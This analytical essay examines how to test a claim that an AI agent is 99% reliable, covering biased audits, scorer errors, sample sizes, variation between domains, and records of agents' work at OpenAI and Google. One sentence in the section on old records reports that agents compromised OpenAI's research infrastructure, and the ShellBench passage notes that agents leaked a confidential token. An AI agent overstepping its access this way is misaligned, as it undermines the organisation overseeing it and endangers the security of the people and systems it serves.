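Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and actually succeeds on 970. The scorer marks 20 of the successes wrong and passes 21 of the 30 failures. The recorded score is 97.1%, close to the true 97%, because the errors nearly cancel out. An auditor then checks only the 29 recorded failures and corrects the 20 mistakes among them. Although every correction is justified, the score rises to 99.1%, much further from the true rate, because the 21 failures that the scorer passed still count as successes.

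Many audits have this weakness. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected a benchmark by examining the tasks a single agent failed, and acknowledges that other agents might reveal other faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so its 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, and the 16% in the table is a minimum. Vendrow and colleagues could not have found a faulty question if every model agreed with the official answer. Dong and colleagues point out that their audit can't detect wrong passes because it included no passes.

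METR's study with maintainers has the opposite gap. The maintainers reviewed every AI change that had passed the tests, but only 31 that had failed, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected good work on one of the 27 tasks, but with so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

### What a fair audit looks like

The best time to look for faults is before the agent runs, when nobody knows which tasks it will fail. Wang and colleagues' audit of task definitions works this way, although it finds more major faults when it also covers agents' runs. If the audit comes later, the auditors should apply the same rules to passes and failures, without knowing whether a run passed or which agent produced it.

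Auditors also need to check enough tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a check of 20 test environments chosen at random, which avoids the bias of looking only at failures. One had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. But finding one wrong answer in 20 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere between 0.1% and 25%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of tasks are faulty, auditors would have to inspect 2,995 random tasks and find nothing wrong. For a test of 299 tasks, inspecting all of them is simpler.

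Most of the work is in checking the runs that the scorer passed. To show that at most 0.5% of passed runs are really failures, leaving the other half of the 1% for recorded failures, a tester has to check 598 randomly chosen passes and find no failures among them. Testers can also measure the scorer directly by giving it correct solutions from several people and solutions with deliberate mistakes. The share of correct solutions it rejects estimates e, and the share of flawed ones it accepts estimates g. The deliberate mistakes have to be as subtle as the agent's own, or the estimate of g will be too low. Many benchmark developers only check that the scorer accepts one reference solution, which can't show that it accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones.

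Auditors make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another team's on 100 mathematics questions and disagreed on one, where the other team's expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A 1% error rate in the audit would be too high for a 99% claim, so at least two people should check each task independently. Buchanan and colleagues tried their AI-assisted audit on 34 random tasks from a second benchmark, and the benchmark's staff reviewed all 34 by hand. The audit flagged 14 tasks, 12 of which were faulty, but it missed a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Two bugs in shared scoring code affected 13 tasks. Because one such bug can make many related results wrong, scoring errors don't necessarily average out as a test gets larger.

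Tasks that are sound at release can become faulty later. Twelve of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench developed their problems after release, when software packages, websites or online services changed. Testers can catch many of these problems by rerunning the reference solutions just before each test. If a repair changes what a task requires, they also need to rerun the agent on it, since the old result came from a different task.

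## Does reliability in one kind of work carry over to another?

Even with sound tasks and accurate scoring, a test supports a 99% claim only for work like the tasks in it. METR's tasks are mostly in software, but most people who delegate work also want to delegate other kinds. An agent's weakness in one small part of the work hardly changes the result at a 50% target, but it can cause nearly all the failures at 99%.

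### How a few hard tasks decide the total

An agent's success rate on a workload is the average of its success rates on each kind of task, weighted by how common that kind is:

overall success rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

An agent's overall success rate is the average of its rates on each kind of task, weighted by each kind's share of the workload. Suppose 95% of an office's tasks are routine and the agent succeeds on 99.8% of them. The other 5% involve scanned forms, and the agent succeeds on 80% of those. The overall rate is 0.95 × 99.8% + 0.05 × 80%, or 98.8%, and tasks with forms account for 84% of the failures. Even if the agent never failed a routine task, its overall rate would be exactly 99%.

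The same agent can be above or below 99% depending on who uses it:

| Share of tasks that involve forms | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 4% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 97.8% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

By comparison, if an agent succeeded on 50% of routine tasks and 30% of forms, an increase in forms from 4% to 10% of its work would lower its overall success rate from 49.2% to 48%, a drop that would go unnoticed.

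A test can also miss a rare kind of task. If a kind makes up 1% of the workload, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of it. For a random sample of 299, the size of the smallest test for a 99% claim, the chance is only 5%. A sample of 299 is large enough to test the overall rate, but it contains about three of the rare tasks, far too few to show how the agent handles them. If those tasks are payments, and a failed payment costs 100 times as much as any other failure, then at equal failure rates payments cause about as much loss as all the other tasks combined.

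### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gave a first answer to the question of how much success rates differ between kinds of work. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and at least a rough estimate of how long people take to do the tasks.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
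| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None calculated |

Results in mathematics were close to those in software, so the result from METR's own suite was not an anomaly. Results in computer use were far behind, although the size of the gap is uncertain. Where a benchmark published only one overall score, METR could not fit a slope and assumed the average slope from its software tasks. The paper on OSWorld, a test in which agents operate desktop programs, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent with that weakness could pass every task in a suite that requires only typed commands, so the results would not reveal it.

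In a later list of limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Since then, the leading 50% horizon in software has grown from under two hours to about a working week. If computer use has stayed 40 to 100 times behind, its horizon is now between 24 minutes and an hour, but the available results don't settle whether the gap is still that large. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an earlier essay, reports that the best OSWorld score at the time was a little over 40%, on tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds and that people completed 73% of the time.

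In November 2026, a benchmark called ShellBench tested agents on personal errands involving emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts, with outdated information and phishing attempts mixed in. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the leading agents failed over a third of attempts, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks. Without human completion times, these rates can't be converted into a time horizon. But the same generation of models succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person a week, and few of these errands would take that long.

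Failure rates also varied widely within ShellBench. Agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%, and failed to conceal a confidential token in 18.6%. An average over such tasks describes none of them well. Results didn't carry over reliably between sets of supporting software either. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one set and 38.1% with another, and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 with the first set but lost to it with the second.

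### When a horizon means anything

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On video benchmarks, that link was too weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that long irrelevant stretches might be masking the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of footage needed to answer them. Doubling that length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

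Video length predicts the models' success only weakly. METR's explanation is that a question about an hour-long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. A person can also skip through a video, so its length doesn't show how long a person would take to answer. Human times might predict the models' success better, but METR found no ready source of them.

Price was also a poor predictor of success in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that lists the price paid for each. METR reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price range, even though expensive jobs would be expected to take longer and be harder. The result is puzzling because human time predicts success well on the software tasks in METR's own suite. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason. Prices may be a poor measure of the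 hours a job takes. If they are a good measure, the link between human time and difficulty depends on how the software tasks were chosen, and a horizon measured on one set may not apply to another.

In its cross-domain study, METR did not use time horizons for a benchmark if more than half of the models on it had slopes below a set minimum. In the notation used here, that minimum is a β of about 0.36, compared with an average of about 0.87 on METR's software tasks. Making a task ten times as long divides the odds of success by 2.3 at a β of 0.36 and by about seven at a β of 0.87.

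On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that took people longer, but this was largely untrue of the best models. Video questions showed the same pattern. Wrong answer keys may partly explain the GPQA result, because a good model's correct answer will be marked wrong if the key is wrong, however little time the question takes people. Human time can therefore stop predicting failures just as they become rare, and a 99% horizon would have to be measured when failures are rare. For an agent that reliable, the kind of task may matter more than its length.

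### Ordinary office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence across kinds of work. It tested models on 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, using 12,078 specific examples. For each task, GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example in text, without tools and with a limit of 700 words.

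People with experience in the job estimated how long the task would take and rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

Task length made surprisingly little difference. When a task took people ten times as long, the share of usable answers fell by about 6.6 percentage points. On METR's curve, GPT-5's success rate falls from 66% on one-hour tasks to 23% on ten-hour ones. Success also varied by type of job, and so did the effect of length:

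| Type of job | Usable answers | Drop for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | No clear effect |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 10 points |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | No clear effect |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3 to 4 points |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 7 points |
| Legal | 49.8% | No clear effect |

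Task length had a statistically clear effect on success in 11 of the 22 types of job. Mertens and colleagues conclude that this relationship can't be generalized from one type of job to another.

Their overall slope corresponds to a β of about 0.12, and even the steepest type of job, personal care, has a β of only about 0.17. Both are well below METR's minimum of 0.36. Calculating horizons from the overall curve would give a 99% horizon about 100 quadrillion times shorter than the 50% one. It makes more sense here to ask what share of legal tasks or care plans the model gets right, because asking how long a task it can do gives no useful answer.

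When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data, the curve was four times as steep as the one from their own data. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten a curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs often don't. The 700-word limit on output may also matter, because long jobs may have been cut down to much easier ones to fit it.

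These results can't support a 99% claim for any type of job. The study had about one rating per answer, and a single reviewer often rejects good work, as METR's software maintainers did. Different people also rated different types of job, so the low legal score could partly reflect strict lawyers. The newest models date from the third quarter of 2025. If progress continued at the 2024–25 pace, the share of usable answers would reach 88% to 97% by 2030, but Mertens and colleagues warn that a different formula could change estimates near the top of the curve.

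### Work that needs judgment

In all the work above, someone could rate the answer soon after seeing it. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks from AI research where a good result is harder to recognize. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

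It is striking that models that complete week-long programming tasks produced no useful designs, but how much this shows depends on the number of attempts. Zero successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, while zero in a hundred would limit it to about 3%. In either case, the length of the software tasks the models can complete did not predict this result.

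A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to show.

The same reasoning casts doubt on test results. Kwa points out in his list for METR that any task a program can score could also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a tester would have to make scorable tasks more realistic than those the AI companies train on, which is hard. An agent is therefore likely to be unusually good at the tasks that are easiest to include in a 299-task test, so passing all of them is weak evidence of how reliable it is at work that no program can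 check.

Differences of this size appear even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running finished models.

### Long editing jobs in 52 fields

A user who hands over a document usually wants several changes made and everything else left alone. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) at Microsoft Research tested whether LLMs can do this. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has about six real documents for each of 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

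Scoring edits in so many fields would normally take an expert in each one. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it is asked to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. A program written for each field compares the content of the two versions and ignores differences that don't matter, such as 200 g of butter written as 0.2 kg. Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

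All 19 models lost content as they edited. After 20 edits, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) were ready. Models did worse on ordinary prose and on unusual formats, such as earnings statements and music notation.

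Someone who tested these models only on Python would conclude that they can edit documents almost perfectly. Python is also the field closest to METR's tasks. Laban and colleagues warn users not to assume that a model's ability in one field extends to others.

Good results on short jobs didn't guarantee good results on long ones, either. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and at 59.9% on documents ten times that size.

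The 98% bar measures how much of the content survives on average, not how often a model succeeds. A model would meet it if nine documents came back perfect and the tenth lost a fifth of its content. Losses of that kind are typical. Models often made several round trips with hardly a mistake and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 6.5% of tests by the second edit and in 38.1% by the twentieth. With only six documents per field, even a perfect record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%, so "ready" is a much weaker standard than a 99% claim.

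Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between edits, and says that it doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. Strong models lost 19% to 34% of the content overall but less than 1% in Python. The notes also say that commercial products can reduce the damage with checks and specialized tools.

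The paper did test a basic agent that could run code and edit files, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it, at 68.3%. Microsoft cautions that this simple setup doesn't represent agents built for a particular job. The method may also exaggerate the harm because some of the damage happens while undoing an edit, which a real user would seldom ask for. Newer models have probably improved the scores as well. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% 16 months later. These objections make the losses a poor estimate of what users experience today, but they explain less of the difference between Python and the other fields, since the models worked under the same conditions in all of them.

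### The case for pooling

If every kind of work needed its own 299-task test, an office with ten kinds would need 2,990 tasks. There are decent arguments for pooling the results instead. Some causes of failure, such as misreading an instruction or stopping too early, are common to all kinds of work, so a test in one area gives some information about the others. AI models have also improved across many kinds of work. METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could measure a trend, and Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most types of job.

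But an agent's abilities can improve together and still be at very different levels. In METR's study, computer use improved about as fast as software work but was still 40 to 100 times behind. Pooling results from different kinds of work is therefore reasonable for forecasting progress or guessing which of two agents is better overall, but much riskier for claiming that an agent is 99% reliable at a particular task.

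Suppose an agent attempts 30 tasks of each of ten kinds. It passes every task in nine kinds and fails three in the tenth. Its overall success rate is 99%, but its rate on the tenth kind is 90%. If the agent were equally reliable on all ten kinds, its three failures would all fall in the same kind only about 1% of the time. Statisticians often estimate the success rate for each kind partly from its own results and partly from the average of the rest. This improves most estimates, but with few tasks per kind it raises the estimate for the agent's weakest kind towards the average, making the agent look safer on those tasks.

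Dividing tests by kind of work can also go too far, because the divisions are endless and nobody can run a separate test for invoices in every language and format. A sensible division groups tasks that require the same tools and skills and whose failures would do about as much harm. If failures then cluster in one kind of task within a group, that kind needs its own test.

### Samples and weights

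A tester who draws tasks at random from the user's actual workload does not need to assume that the agent is equally reliable at every kind of work. If the agent completes 299 such tasks without a failure, that supports a 99% claim for the workload as a whole, even if the agent is better at some kinds of work than others. The claim has to state the mix of work, because it no longer applies if the mix changes. The result is also weak evidence about any one kind of work. A tester would need to sample about 29,900 tasks at random to collect 299 examples of a kind that makes up 1% of the workload.

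Sampling each kind of task separately takes more tests at first, but the results can still be used if the mix changes. For the office with 5% forms, it would be enough to show that the agent fails at most 0.5% of routine tasks and at most 10% of forms, since 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% is just under 1%. For 95% confidence in both limits together, the agent would have to complete 736 routine tasks and 36 forms without a failure, a total of 772 tasks instead of 299. If forms later grow to 10% of the work, the office can recalculate with the new weights and find that its guarantee has fallen from 99% to about 98.5%, without running the agent again.

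Separate samples also let the tester set stricter limits where failures do more harm. The office might accept one failure in ten on forms that a clerk will read anyway, but require 99.9% reliability on payments, which would take 2,995 test payments without a failure. If that is too many, the office can exclude payments from the claim and have a person make them.

Passing the test will probably change the mix of tasks the agent is given. An office that trusts an agent with routine tasks will start giving it other kinds of work, which the old results don't cover. Each new kind of task needs its own sample before the 99% claim can include it.

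## What do records of real work show about high success rates?

A company that already uses agents could collect a large sample of tasks from its own work without writing any test tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. The work is also varied. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter gets more than 85% of their AI output from Codex, its coding agent, and the rest from ChatGPT. Records on this scale could soon include the 299 tasks of any common kind that a 99% claim needs, or even the 2,995 that a 99.9% claim needs. It is harder to find out which of those tasks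 succeeded and how well their success predicts success on the next one.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks its research staff had given to coding agents between January and July. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success generally rose over the period, but people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

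In November, OpenAI followed up with figures to October, this time for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below 95%, let alone 99%, and so are the rates for particular kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The highest rate among OpenAI's main findings was 79%, for monitoring training runs. Agents could have been 99% reliable at monitoring only if about a fifth of the requests were impossible.

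OpenAI's two October rates give a rough success curve of METR's form. If the tasks in each group were typically near its middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the slope β is about 0.66, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. For March, the same calculation gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. But rounding in the published percentages could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October, so it may have grown substantially or not at all. The October curve also gives a 99% horizon of about eight seconds, which is no more reliable than the other 99% horizons calculated from longer tasks.

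Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, and said that people remained involved even where agents had automated parts of it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared both companies' data with benchmark results. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. On these figures, agents at both companies could have reached 95% or 99% only on shorter tasks.

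Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which gives 80% horizons of about six and nine hours respectively. Naam concludes that charts like METR's may be right about the benchmark but are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap between the two is growing.

### How much of the gap is real?

Real requests are often less clear than test tasks. Lee points out that in a workplace it may not be obvious what needs doing, and that goals can change while people work. Requests that nobody could fulfill make an agent look less reliable than it is. If 10% of OpenAI's requests at every length were impossible, the rough October curve would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the remaining tasks, up from 16. If half were impossible, the horizon would be about four and a half hours, which is still only half the benchmark-based estimate, so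 impossible requests can't explain the whole gap.

More of the gap could be explained by whose times are being compared. METR's human times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on fixes to METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, a 16-minute task there might take METR's testers between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster, but replies that the gaps he found are much larger. He is right that a tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times. But if OpenAI's estimates describe an ordinary programmer who is new to the task, most of this correction would not apply.

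The companies and METR may also mean different things by success. A test suite can pass work that a colleague would send back, and a small difference in standards has a large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent's slope is 0.6, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's on METR's curve, and researchers reject a tenth of the work that passes a test. To satisfy the researchers 80% of the time, the agent has to pass the test 89% of the time. That doubles the odds of success it needs, so the tasks have to be about a third as long.

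OpenAI's September success rates included successes with human help, while its November headline figures are for agents working alone. METR's agents also work alone, so the November figures are the better comparison. Those figures may still slightly understate the agents' success, because a researcher who steps in halfway through a task might only have changed their mind about what they wanted.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because he extrapolates it using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. If the index overstated a model's ability at METR's tasks by five points, the estimated horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The longest measured 80% horizon he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes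 and about 27 times Google's nine minutes, although neither company made that model.

The extrapolated figures still look plausible. The best recent models have a 50% horizon of about a 40-hour working week on METR's tasks. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The same ratio would give these models an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, close to the nine hours implied for OpenAI. If their 80% horizon were ten times shorter than their 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would be four hours.

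A tenfold difference between experts and newcomers, combined with a threefold difference from stricter standards, would account for nearly all of a 33-fold gap. But this is only arithmetic until someone times newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's real tasks and scores the agents' results the way METR does. For now, the gap is weak evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and much stronger evidence that people can't apply benchmark horizons directly to their own work. Managers usually know how long a job takes the staff who normally do it, and they judge the result by whether it is usable. If their work resembles OpenAI's, 16 minutes is a better guide for them than nine hours.

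METR found an earlier sign of this gap in its original study, when it compared agents' results on the messier and tidier halves of its longer tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that these tasks are the more realistic ones. The models were from early 2025 or before, and the 30% figure averages over tasks of many lengths, so it doesn't give a time horizon for messy work today. Even the messier tasks came with complete instructions and a way to score the result. Real work often has neither, so the difference between METR's two halves may well understate the difference between its tasks and real work.

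### People choose what to hand over

A record of real work covers only the tasks people chose to give an agent, even if every outcome is scored correctly. If staff hand over only their routine work, a 99.5% success rate doesn't show how the agent would do on their other work.

The same problem makes it hard to measure progress from a record. OpenAI warned that part of the rise between March and October may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Its September post supports this concern, reporting that use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs had grown notably. Those are two of the kinds of work agents do best. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November data, gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

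Such a shift could raise the average a lot. If 20% of tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and the rest are writing code for running finished models, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 47% without any improvement in the agent. OpenAI's actual mix is more complicated, and according to the same post, researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level work, which could have lowered the rates.

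People sometimes give agents the hard tasks too. Trying an agent takes a researcher little time, so some may hand over problems they expect it to fail at, in case it succeeds. A record can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent would do on the whole workload.

Random assignment would fix this. Staff would list their tasks as they came up, and a random draw would decide which ones went to the agent, whether or not anyone expected it to succeed. A person would check each result before it took effect, so a failed payment or a bad email would do no harm. The agent's tasks would then be a fair sample of the workload, and 299 of them without a failure would support a 99% claim.

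A less demanding version would randomly assign only the tasks that staff normally keep. If staff already delegate 80% of their work, the agent would meet a 99% claim for the whole workload by failing at most 0.5% of those tasks and at most 3% of the rest, since 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the company would need 736 of the usual tasks and 122 randomly chosen tasks of the kind staff normally keep, all without a failure. The 736 might already be in the company's records, if someone had checked them properly.

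A company that plans never to delegate the other 20% doesn't need to test the agent on it, and can limit the claim to the tasks its staff choose to hand over. But the claim then depends on the staff's judgment as well as on the agent. New staff, or the same staff once they have more confidence in the agent, may hand over different tasks.

### Many failures go unnoticed

A record of accepted work shows how often people were satisfied, but people can be satisfied with work that contains mistakes. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers reported that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Close supervision gets harder as people run more agents at once. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and more than a tenth at least 16. If people notice only half of the failures,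 an agent that fails 2% of the time will appear 99% reliable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can hide failures in the same way. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, with 693 clear successes, 7 clear failures and 300 outcomes that nobody can establish. Without the uncertain ones, the success rate is 99%. If a tenth of those 300 tasks failed and the rest succeeded, the true rate is 96.3%. Excluding uncertain tasks may be a reasonable way to get a rough figure at the success rates OpenAI reported, but at 99% there are so few failures that all of them could easily be among the excluded tasks.

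To find unnoticed failures, a company has to audit work it has already accepted. Auditors would examine a random sample much more thoroughly than a busy user would, for example by redoing a calculation from the source documents. The auditors should not be the people who accepted the work, because those people have already missed any errors in it. Part of the sample should be several months old, because some failures show up only later, as when a program works until somebody gives it an unusual file.

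Checking for unnoticed failures takes a manageable number of audits. If a company has records of 10,000 tasks and people noticed failures in 30 of them, the known failure rate is 0.3%, so a 99% success rate allows at most another 0.7% that nobody noticed. To show with 95% confidence that the unnoticed failure rate is no higher than 0.7%, auditors would have to check 427 accepted tasks and find no failures. They would also have to resolve any uncertain cases or count them as failures.

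Someone outside the company that sells the agent should choose the sample. The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in an earlier OpenAI paper on agent use came from OpenAI itself, which has a financial incentive to promote its product. OpenAI's later posts report low success rates, and one reason to believe them is that they don't help sell the product. A 99% rate would help sell it, so there would be good reason to doubt that rate if the company had also chosen which tasks to count.

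Despite these faults, a record can disprove a 99% claim much more easily than it can support one. A failure that somebody noticed is usually real, unless the request was impossible. Ten such failures in 300 fair tasks would be enough to reject the claim for that kind of work, however many others went unnoticed. A record with no failures may only mean that nobody looked for them, and even with perfect checking it has to be large to support the claim. OpenAI's minimum of 50 sessions for a point on its September chart is reasonable for tracking a trend, but 50 successes out of 50 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

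### Old records describe old agents

Records also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It published its success rates for October on November 18, the same day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who then switched to the new model had no record of its work.

A company that gives an agent 100 tasks of a certain kind each week needs three weeks to collect the 299 tasks for a 99% claim and about 30 weeks to collect the 2,995 for a 99.9% claim. If a new model arrives every two months, the company can finish the first test before the model changes, but not the second. Combining results from several models would produce a larger sample, but its success rate would describe a mixture of agents, most of which the company no longer uses.

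An agent's reliability can change even when its model doesn't. In July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training models and restored it with significant new restrictions. Its teams had to change how they worked. An agent that was dependable before July might have started failing because it could no longer reach a file or tool it relied on.

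The remedy is to keep using one fixed version of the model and its supporting software, and to test each replacement before switching. Records make this easier by supplying real tasks for the test. A company could save the starting files and instructions from a random sample of recent tasks, run the new version on copies, and audit the results. It should draw a fresh sample each time. For tasks it can't rerun, such as customer conversations, it could send a random share of new work to the new version while the old one handles the rest.

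The company can start using the new version before finishing the full test. If the agent completes 59 tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time, which would catch a serious fault introduced by the update. People would keep checking all of its work until it had completed 299 tasks without a failure. At 100 tasks a week, that takes about three weeks after every update, so a company that updates every two months would spend more than a third of the year checking everything. It might save more work by skipping every other update.
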